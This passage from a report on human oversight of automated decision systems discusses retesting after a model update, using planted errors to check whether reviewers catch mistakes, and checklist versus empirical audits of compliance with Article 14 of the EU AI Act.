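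This comparison doesn't show how many errors the two versions share or whether the new one makes its errors with high confidence. Before the switch, the office also has to confirm on fresh cases that its routing threshold still works. It should then replace its planted errors with ones typical of the new version, tell reviewers what has changed and audit more unreviewed decisions for the first few weeks. If an outside company supplies the system, the contract should require notice of every update, since the office can't retest after a change it doesn't know about.

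Changes in staff, workload or the reviewers' screen affect the reviewers more than they affect the model, so after such a change the office can repeat the planted-error test without repeating the whole audit.

### Testing for legal compliance

In the workshop paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum examine how an auditor could test whether oversight meets Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. A later version appeared as a book chapter in 2026.

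The simplest test is a checklist, covering, for example, whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers an example for hiring systems, in which the provider describes and justifies its assessment of the oversight measures and explains how controls such as pause, override and shutdown work. Such checklists take little effort to complete and can expose a missing control. But a process like the one ProPublica described at Cigna might pass many of the checks, since qualified doctors signed every denial and could presumably have refused to.

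In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set period while the auditor records whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. The claims office would learn much the same from planted errors and rechecked overrides. An empirical test costs more than a checklist and requires people who know how to run such studies, and its results may not apply to other workplaces. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives no clear answer.

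Some legal requirements have no agreed measure. A test can count missed errors, but fairness has several definitions, and no system can satisfy them all at once. It is also unclear how often an organisation should retest, or whether a software update or a change of staff should trigger a new test. Standards bodies are working on guidance. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if the organisation may justify it afterwards. An organisation that sets its detection target and stopping rules before it sees the results can better defend itself against the suspicion that it chose them to fit those results.

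*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* points out that until the high-risk duties start to apply, contracts will largely determine whether human oversight has to be real. For instance, a company buying a claims service could require the supplier to report each quarter what share of planted errors it detected, and could reserve the right to plant errors itself.
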